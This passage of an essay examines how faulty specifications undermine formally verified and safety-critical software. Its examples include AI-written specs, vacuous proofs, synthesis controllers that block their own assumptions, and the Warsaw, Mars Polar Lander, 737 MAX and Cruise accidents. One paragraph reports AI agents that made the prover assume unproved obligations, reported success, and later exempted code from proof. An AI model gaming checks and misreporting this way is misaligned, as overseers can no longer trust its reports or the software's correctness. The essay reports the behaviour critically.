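Most specifications start as prose, so somebody has to translate them into logic. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call a translation faithful if it is both sound, meaning it accepts only input–output pairs that the prose allows, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them. The best of the six AI models they tested wrote a faithful specification for 78 per cent of the tasks.

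Their running example is a program that finds the leftmost position of a number $k$ in a sorted list, or returns −1 if $k$ is absent. Each half of the specification can go wrong in either direction:

| | Accepts too much (unsound) | Accepts too little (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Checks only the list's length, so it admits unsorted lists | Demands strictly increasing lists, so it excludes lists with repeats |
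| Postcondition | Allows any position that holds $k$ | Never allows −1 |

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a wrong program may pass against an unsound specification, while a correct program may fail against an incomplete one. That is right for postconditions, but preconditions work the other way round, so one that is too strict can let a wrong program pass. Suppose the postcondition correctly requires the leftmost position of $k$, and the precondition requires a strictly increasing list. Each number then occurs at most once, so any position that holds $k$ is the leftmost, and an ordinary binary search, which starts in the middle, can be proved correct. But if it searches the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 for 20, it returns position 2 (counting from 0), and the right answer is 1.

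The dangerous mistakes are a postcondition that accepts too much and a precondition that accepts too little. The opposite mistakes make the proof of a correct program fail, so somebody will probably investigate.

### How a valid proof can mislead

A program proved correct can still have a bug if the postcondition is too weak to exclude it. An AI model recently converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. According to Lean (2026), a presentation on the language's website, the model proved that compressing and then decompressing any data within a stated size limit returns the original. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller or readable by other programs, and it doesn't limit what the decompressor may do with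 a corrupt file. The converted library also passed a test suite, which is separate evidence.

In April 2026 a programmer tested the verified library by fuzzing it, or feeding it large numbers of distorted inputs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two flaws, although the proofs were valid. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no theorem covered that behaviour. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code on which every Lean program depends.

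Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar cases from a project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software. The verifier discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, the statements it had to prove, but one agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the handshake worked but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without trouble. The proofs for that module covered only run-time errors such as overflow, not whether the keys were correct.

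A specification can hold vacuously, because the situation it covers never occurs. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant", an example from *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, holds in any system where nobody sends a request. Similarly, an engineer might require a tank's alarm to sound whenever the float reads above 2.10 m. If the float cannot read above 2.00 m, a program with no alarm meets this requirement. A tool can detect the problem by replacing "the alarm sounds" with a condition that is always false and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the alarm clause had no effect on the original result.

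In 1997 researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But in *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted that engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem, so a slow search for vacuities can produce results that engineers do not want.

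A precondition can make an entire specification vacuous by excluding every input the program must handle. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed an example whose postcondition accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs. The specification scored well even though it required nothing of the program on those inputs. They built the example by hand to expose a blind spot in the scoring, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

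A proof that depends on an assumption about the plant places no limit on the program once that assumption fails, as when the tank's float jams. Suppose the specification requires the level to stay below 1.90 m as long as the reading is within 5 cm of the truth. A program that holds the valve open whenever a second sensor shows a 6 cm discrepancy would satisfy it. No sensible programmer would write that, but software that searches for a program could produce it because the specification allows it.

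### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "again and again". A tool then constructs a controller that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists. This removes most implementation errors, so the specification matters even more. It usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold".

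Suppose a robot carries parcels from a corridor into a storeroom. A clerk inside opens the only door, which swings into the corridor and cannot open while the robot stands against it. The robot can deliver nothing if the clerk never opens the door, so the engineer specifies that if the door opens again and again, the robot delivers again and again. The tool looks for a strategy that satisfies this specification whatever the clerk does. One such strategy is to wait clear of the door, go in when it opens, put the parcel down and come out. Another is to drive up to the door and stay there. The door then never opens, so the specification holds because its "if" part is false. Both controllers are correct, and the one that blocks the door is much simpler.

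The obvious corrections do not work well. If the engineer drops the condition and just requires deliveries, no controller can meet the specification, because the clerk may never open the door. Requiring both that the door open and that the robot deliver fails for the same reason. Forbidding the robot to stand against the door helps, but the engineer has to think of that rule, and the robot might then leave a parcel against the door instead.

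Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare a system that meets its specification by making an assumption false to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one. In their formal example, a system must grant each request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it has been granted. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after one request the client may not ask again, so the requests stop and the assumption is false. A stricter reading of "the assumptions imply the guarantees", common in practical tools, rules this out by requiring the system to keep its guarantees until an assumption has failed. But if the grant only has to come "eventually", the system never breaks its promise at any particular moment, so refusing all grants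 is acceptable again.

Synthesis tools can produce controllers that meet their specification by making one of its assumptions false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, gave the synthesis tool slugs a maze of six cells shared by two robots. Each robot had two target cells to visit again and again. The tool controlled one robot and assumed that the other would keep reaching its targets. The robots were meant to take turns in the narrow middle passage. In the controller that slugs returned, the robot waits for the other to move away, drives onto one of its target cells and stays there forever. If the other robot does not move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the passage instead.

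Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test on larger mazes, and the standard algorithm's controller blocked the other robot in every maze where blocking was possible. In a maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, that controller had 64 states, compared with 5,799 for one that let the other robot through. When they changed the rules so that the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled robot, blocking became impossible, and the standard algorithm's controller grew to 3,926 states.

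One family of repairs changes how the tool scores outcomes. Bloem and colleagues set out several scoring schemes. With only one door into the storeroom, three long-run outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Standard score | Score that favours guarantees | Cooperative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door keeps opening, deliveries continue | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Door keeps opening, deliveries stop | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
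| Door stops opening, deliveries stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of scores within a column matters. The standard score ranks blocking the door as high as delivering. The other columns rank delivery higher, but a tool that maximises the worst case still has no reason to prefer waiting to blocking. The clerk may never open the door, so both robots can guarantee only the same score, 1 in the middle column and 0 on the right. To prefer waiting, the tool must also compare the strategies against each possible behaviour of the clerk. Waiting never scores lower than blocking, and it scores higher if the clerk keeps opening the door. Game theorists say that waiting dominates blocking, and some of the methods that Bloem and colleagues survey look for strategies that no other strategy dominates.

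Majumdar and colleagues instead add a condition they call non-conflictingness, which requires that the assumptions can still come true after any sequence of events. The blocking robot violates this condition as soon as it reaches the door. An engineer cannot add the condition as another line in the specification, because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did. A log in which the door stays shut looks the same whether or not the clerk was able to open it. The condition therefore needs a new algorithm. Their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the standard one but took roughly ten times as long on the mazes.

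The repair assumes a very flexible environment. A robot that blocked the door for all but one second of every hour would pass, since the clerk could in principle open it in that second. Majumdar and colleagues describe a second robot that must go back to recharge before it can reach its next target, but the synthesised controller leaves only the direct route open.

A controller can also behave badly when an assumption fails through no fault of its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that guarantees its timing on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the specification no longer demands anything, and the system may stop serving every plane. Researchers have proposed controllers that tolerate a limited number of violations, that keep the damage in proportion to the violation, or that warn a human operator in time to take over.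 Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against four goals:

- meeting the guarantees when the assumptions hold
- doing as well as possible when they fail
- still trying when the worst case is hopeless
- helping the environment to keep the assumptions

None of the eleven achieved all four.

### Faults in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and guessed which might be false. They then ran the systems while a fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. When they found a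 bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, which correspond to the plant in a control system. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi deleted its old snapshot from the disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could lose data. A developer could call these implementation errors in the connecting layer, but for the proved program they were false assumptions about its environment.

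Two bugs were in specifications. Clients of systems like IronFleet generally expect the server to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not regard it as a bug. In Chapar, a test program was meant to check that if a post announcing a photo had arrived, the photo had arrived too. It checked the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

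The other three bugs were in the verification tools. One build script stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that reported no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, any program appeared to be verified, including one that asserted a falsehood. A separate packaging mistake caused the prover to crash.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified distributed protocols, the difficult part that the proofs were meant to secure, despite searching for more than eight months. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, they plausibly explain the difference by noting that a verified component fails only if its code contains a mistake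 and the specification or verifier contains a matching one. This protection is weaker when one AI model writes both the code and the specification.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in the formal specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, works through three of the four. In one, the specification of a decompression step added the wrong rounding constant, so that at the coarsest setting it turned 0 into 832. The program used the right constant. A proof linking the two should have failed and exposed the error, but the build settings made the verifier accept it without checking.

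The AI agents in Philipp's project did something similar on their own. When one agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, then reported success. Philipp's instructions now forbid this, but an agent later avoided proof in another way, by marking sections of code as exempt.

Specifications can also be impossible to satisfy. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software, reports an audit of its own 43 code repositories that found 38 specification defects in nine of them. Some specifications contradicted each other, and others were impossible for any program to satisfy. Verifiers have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a short, bogus proof of the theorem pass as checked. The Lean developers have since fixed the bug. Several groups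 have written independent versions of the core program that checks Lean proofs, so users do not have to rely on only one.

Proof is still worthwhile despite these gaps. Bhargavan (2026), a developer of one of the libraries that Kobeissi criticised, agrees in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs mostly turn up outside the verified parts. An older library, HACL*, has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found an error in the specifications, and most of the other bugs were in the unverified C. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on about one per cent of the code. Verification also requires less human effort than it used to. Philipp estimates that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand, though this rests on a single comparison.

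Writing the specification can be useful even when the proof finds nothing wrong. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in that widely used code. The work did find missing safety annotations and incorrect safety comments, because a formal specification has to state exactly what a caller must ensure. Similarly, to prove that the tank cannot overflow, a control engineer has to write down the assumption that the reading is within 5 cm of the true level, which a technician can then check with a dipstick.

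## Accidents in which the software did what it was specified to do

People wrote all the control rules in this section and the documents behind them, so the accidents show what specification errors do to safety-critical equipment when no language model is involved. They involve an airliner that could not brake, a Mars lander that probably switched off its engines in mid-air, another airliner that repeatedly pushed its own nose down, and a driverless car that moved with a person trapped underneath.

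### Warsaw, 1993

An airliner slows on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Ground spoilers are wing panels that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers and ground spoilers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The software therefore must enable both devices as soon as the aircraft lands and block them until then.

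No sensor detects landing directly, so the designers of the Airbus A320 had to define it by other measurements. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) states that the spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override either rule.

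On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain as a weather front crossed the airfield. Earlier crews had reported sudden wind changes, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed, and banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. By then the wind had swung behind them, and they touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

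The right landing gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left gear did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the software kept the spoilers down and the reversers shut, although the pilots had pulled the reverser levers five seconds earlier. The wheel brakes, which work only once the wheels turn fast enough, began working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on. One pilot and one passenger died, out of 70 people on board.

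At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. Raised spoilers would have put that weight on the wheels, but the program would not raise them until the weight was there. The program could also detect a landing from wheel speed, but the commission thought the tyres were probably riding on a film of water from the start, and sliding wheels are slow to spin up. A fast landing on a wet runway can therefore keep both conditions from being met, even though they look independent.

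Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that people discuss the behaviour of computers in such accidents without the numbers needed to judge whether it mattered. The flight recorder data allow a rough estimate of the effect of the nine-second delay. Between full touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft decelerated at an average of 1.9 m/s². At that rate from first contact, it would have stopped about 40 m before the end. The commission calculated that excess ground speed lengthened the landing roll by about 40 per cent. Without that excess, the aircraft would have stopped on the runway even with the delay.

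The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could have abandoned the landing and gone around. It also listed the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual as influences on the crew. It asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would work regardless of the logic's output, though such a control would bring back some of the risk of deployment in flight that the logic was meant to prevent. The accident still counts as a specification error because the software followed its rules and an aircraft on the ground could not use its brakes.

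### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was to descend the last stretch on rocket engines. The engines had to keep firing until touchdown and then stop within 50 milliseconds, or their thrust could tip the lander over. Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 m up.

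The lander's builder, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, wrote its requirements at two levels. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from a review board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory set up, compares the requirements for the whole system with those that the programmers received:

| Requirements for the system | Requirements for the software |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the processor's load constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during the descent |
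| Do not use the data until 12 m above the surface (later changed to 40 m) | None |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that has failed | When landing detection is switched on, mark a sensor as bad if it shows touchdown on two readings in a row |
| Touchdown means two readings in a row from one sensor | Touchdown means two readings in a row from any one good sensor |

The missing line was the only protection against the false signal, but it specified an altitude without giving the reason or mentioning false signals.

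The program began reading the sensors minutes before landing. Whenever a sensor showed contact twice in a row, the program stored the value "true" for that leg and never reset it to "false". At 40 m it checked the sensors for faults. The false signal had long ended by then, so the sensor read correctly and passed. The program then checked for a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act. All three conditions were met, so it would have cut the engines at once. The lander would have fallen the remaining 40 m and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour.

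Whether this happened depended on how long the false signal lasted. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never produce two in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always will. A 16-millisecond signal will produce two in a row about 60% of the time. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest false signals lasted 26.5 milliseconds in one test and 25 in the other, so either would have caused a crash in a real landing.

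The 2001 lander's software already had the repair, a single line that set the stored value to "false" before each check.

The project had several chances to notice the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but the code review two weeks later did not include the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a mistake in a drawing had led to faulty wiring, so no sensor signal got through. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software handled it correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence. An engineer eventually found the fault by accident during a test of the 2001 lander, after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and being surprised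 to see the engines stop later anyway.

The lander sent no data during its descent, and no one heard from it again. JPL's board nonetheless had little doubt that premature shutdown was the probable cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other failures that the board considered plausible, including an unsurvivable landing site and a parachute draped over the lander. The software fault and its effect in tests are certain, but its role in the loss is an inference.

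As with the misread tank limit in the first section, whether the program was correct depends on which document it is judged against. It met the software requirements, since it generated a landing event from two consecutive readings and checked for bad sensors when told to. It arguably violated the system requirements, though a programmer could have replied that it did not "use" the data before 40 m because it took no action until then. A test that recorded only the time of engine shutdown would have missed the problem, which would have appeared only if the test fed in a false signal early and then removed it. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software specification nor any of the test plans called for such a check.

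The instruction to begin reading early also came from experience. Sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions, so the engineers spread the work evenly. That fix created the period in which the program could record a false landing.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep angles they tended to lift the nose, so pilots would not have felt the steadily increasing resistance on the control column that the certification rules require. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS had to act when the nose really was too high and leave the pilots able to fly the aircraft when something went wrong.

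MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to determine the nose's position, and it read that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the reading was too high. An early version also required a high g-force and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. MCAS stopped if a pilot corrected the movement with the switches on the control column, but five seconds after the pilot released them, it could start again and move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

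Boeing based these rules on the assumption that a pilot would recognise an unwanted movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. If that were true, one bad sensor would be only a nuisance.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes how a Lion Air crew coped with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October 2018. Their 737 MAX left Denpasar with a newly replaced sensor that read wrongly. Just after take-off the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking for the whole 96-minute flight. The displays disagreed about speed and altitude. The captain handed control to the first officer, but a few seconds after each correction the stabiliser moved the nose down again. After three such movements the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold, and the captain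 switched off the electric trim, about eight minutes after departure. He switched it back on a few minutes later, but the nose-down movement returned almost immediately. He switched it off again and used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

A third qualified pilot riding in the cockpit helped this crew by noticing that the aircraft was diving. The crew did not know the cause, and the captain's report blamed a different function, the speed trim system, for "running to the wrong direction". He did not tell the engineer about the shaking column or the switches, and the maintenance log mentioned neither. The next morning another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

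On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the electric trim, but at their speed they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The investigators agreed that MCAS contributed to both accidents but disagreed about which other causes to include. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, wrong assumptions about pilots, a mistake in calibrating the replacement sensor, and missing log entries. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from the Ethiopian accident bureau, gives a single probable cause. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian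 flight 302* quotes it as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS after false sensor data. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected to the omission of the crew's handling from the cause, and that the French agency also identified pilot error. The NTSB also concluded that something, most likely a bird, had torn the vane off the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor, and complained that the Ethiopian report had left out the evidence for this.

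The dispute over whether a bird broke the Ethiopian sensor hardly matters to the specification. MCAS accepted a single sensor's reading as correct, so it responded the same way to a badly calibrated sensor in Indonesia and a broken one in Ethiopia. The argument about the pilots is relevant because the specification relied on them as a safeguard. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidance but wrong.

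American inquiries showed how the assumption went uncorrected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities, found in October 2019 that information about MCAS was scattered across the certification documents, so the regulator never assessed it as a single function. The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests for its safety assessment moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column and conflicting displays that the Lion Air crews faced.

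The revised MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, has three changes to its specification. It compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much, it acts only once for each high reading, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract by pulling the column. The aircraft also had software that did not match its specification. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional extra. Boeing found this error in 2017 and had not corrected it when the Lion Air aircraft crashed.

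### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

After a collision, a driverless car should not make injuries worse or block traffic longer than it must. San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about stalled robotaxis blocking its engines. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, resolved the conflict between these two goals with a rule that the car stay where it was after some types of collision and pull over out of traffic after others.

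On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the event as a side collision, and the rule for side collisions was to pull over. The car drove on for about 20 feet (6 m), at up to about 7 miles an hour, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

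Two things went wrong, and they need different repairs. First, the software misclassified the collision, which was a frontal impact with a person who was now under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data for Cruise, found that a camera on the car's left side still had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software was not tracking her. This was closer to an implementation error than to a specification error. Second, the rule worked as intended but allowed the car to move on the basis of that one classification, with no separate check that nobody was lying beneath or beside it.

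Either better perception or a stricter rule would have prevented the dragging. Better perception would have made the old rule work, but only in collisions the software classified correctly. A stricter rule, under which the car stays still unless it has good evidence that the space around and under it is clear, would have worked even with the wrong classification, but it would also leave more cars stopped in the road. Cruise changed the response. Its November 2023 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, described updated software for all 950 vehicles that would keep the car still in more situations. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

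The company also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. It published the firm's report in January 2024, with Exponent's analysis attached. The lawyers concentrated on what Cruise had told the authorities, and found poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California had by then suspended Cruise's permits.

In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a very similar recall. An electric-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into one of its cars as the car braked to give way, and fell beside it. The car then finished its turn before stopping. It did not touch the rider again, but Zoox changed the software so that its cars would stay still after contact with a person who might be close enough to be hurt.

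Waymo's recall of more than 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 is harder to classify. The software could let a car pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. In an Atlanta incident that prompted a federal investigation, the car stopped and then drove round the front of the bus. A rule written for stop signs would have this effect, because a driver may leave a stop sign once the way is clear but must wait for a school bus until its lights go out. But a correct rule would do the same if the car lost sight of the lights. Recall notices describe the behaviour and the remedy but seldom quote the specification, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the specification was wrong.

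### How far to trust case reports

Accident reports are the most detailed evidence available on specification errors, partly because investigators can take equipment apart and demand documents. They are poor evidence of how often the errors occur, because they cover only cases in which something dramatic happened. Fault records are better suited to that question. The Lufthansa aircraft had completed 6,721 flights when it crashed, and its braking rules had presumably raised no alarm on the others. Landings on which the rules correctly kept a reverser shut do not lead to accident reports.

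While searching for the cause of the Mars lander's loss, JPL's board found a second fault, in a timer that was meant to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived from Earth. After landing, the program ran the timer only if it had already received a command. If the main receiver had failed during descent, no command could have arrived, and the timer would never have started. A separate setting reset the timer whenever the lander woke from sleep, so it could never reach its 24-hour limit. The requirement was sound and resembled those of earlier missions, so this one was an ordinary design and coding error. Reviews and tests had missed it, and if the lander had arrived safely with its receiver working, probably nobody would have found it.

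Once investigators know which requirement was missing, its importance is obvious, but the engineers had to find it among all the others. Some of the warnings were specific, though. Before Mars Polar Lander's landing attempt, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a tree of possible failures that included a premature touchdown signal. They read the builder's description of the software and its tests and were satisfied, but the description was wrong about how the program behaved. In the case of MCAS, the ten-second simulator result existed years before the first crash. Hindsight may exaggerate how clearly this evidence stood out at the time, but it was available before the accidents.

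Investigators also classify causes for their own purposes, and they rarely set out to determine whether the program matched its specification. The Indonesian and Ethiopian reports both state that their aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the Indonesian agency, KNKT, warns that its reports may mislead anyone who uses them for another purpose. The published logic makes it fairly easy to judge whether the program matched its specification for the A320 and the Mars lander. This is harder to judge for Cruise, because the main source for the rule is the company's own filing.

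Some people would say that calling these accidents specification errors misses the point, because they were failures of organisations. That argument is strong for the Mars lander, which had about half the money of the previous successful lander. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many important areas each depended on one person. Warwick reports that an independent assessment found the lander and its companion orbiter underfunded by about 30 per cent from the start. The House committee likewise gave much of its attention to production pressure at Boeing and to the regulator's reliance on Boeing employees to approve Boeing's work.

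An accident can result from both poor management and a specification error. Overwork on the project could have led to a coding mistake, a cracked weld or no fault at all. In this case, a sentence was missing from a requirements document, so testing the program against that document did not reveal the fault. More staff might have kept the sentence in, or allowed the sensor engineer to attend the code review. But an organisation with enough money and time can still make a wrong assumption about the world. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's expectations of pilots followed industry guidance, which suggests that at least one of these errors would have looked acceptable in a better-run company too.

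## Fault records and field reports

Engineers have counted faults in human-written control software since at least the early 1990s, and their counts give some idea of how common specification errors are. Records of faults in AI-written software are newer, and most cover kinds of faults that specification errors do not produce.

### Counts from human-written systems

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) studies software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. For each error with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, it examines what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what weakness in the project made that mistake likely.

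About half of these errors (52 per cent on Voyager, 47 per cent on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software had the required function but carried it out wrongly. The others were missing operations, wrong limits or conditions, and faulty interactions with the rest of the spacecraft. Most of the errors look like ordinary bugs, but Lutz found that the main cause of every type except the interaction faults was that developers had not recognised or understood the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the errors with that cause.

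"Nearly half" is a share of the errors that involved recognising requirements, so specification errors may not make up half of all 209. A more useful finding is that safety-related errors tended to start in inadequate requirements, while errors with no bearing on safety started more often in the design phase. The developers had often worked with incomplete information about the hardware and false assumptions about the software's operating environment. Testers caught all of these errors, so the sample leaves out any that testing could not expose.

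Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looked at failures of industrial control systems in service. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses case studies to show that people could have prevented the failures. The trade site FMLink, in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the breakdown by primary cause for all 34 incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents (worked out from the share) |
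|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44 per cent figure comes from 15 of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. But HSE chose them to teach a lesson about prevention, and it did not change the analysis after the 1995 first edition, so all the incidents are more than thirty years old. The count also covers control systems as a whole, not just their software.

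A later study, Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, examined 326 reports of unexpected behaviour from the testing of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers, and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. It found that people had learned something new about a requirement in 65 of the test reports (20 per cent) and 25 of the flight reports (13 per cent). In 27 of those 65 test reports, the software behaved correctly but the testers had expected something else. Excluding such misunderstandings leaves 38 test reports and 18 flight reports that involved new or incomplete requirements, roughly one in ten of all the reports examined.

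Even that includes four cases that nobody would blame on the original authors, because the specification had been adequate for the spacecraft as launched. In each, engineers wrote a new software requirement during flight to deal with hardware that had failed or worn, as when a damaged solar array would not deploy properly.

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by NASA's Lorraine Prokop, categorizes 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine tenths of them in aerospace, that two NASA teams spent two years collecting. In each incident, software behaved unexpectedly, and different code might have prevented the trouble. Extra code would have averted the problem in 22 of the 55 (40 per cent). Only ten were programming errors in the traditional sense, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. In this sample, an AI model that never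 made a programming mistake would have prevented at most ten of the incidents.

Prokop hesitates to equate the 40 per cent with missing requirements. In 2007, for example, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Somebody could have written a requirement to account for the date line, but real requirements documents are rarely so detailed, and Prokop thinks a realistic test might have been a better way to find the error.

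### Why the shares depend on the classifier

These figures run from about 10 to 44 per cent, and much of the spread comes from the categories. Three faults in the water tank from the first section show how. The HSE, Lutz and Prokop schemes would probably sort them like this:
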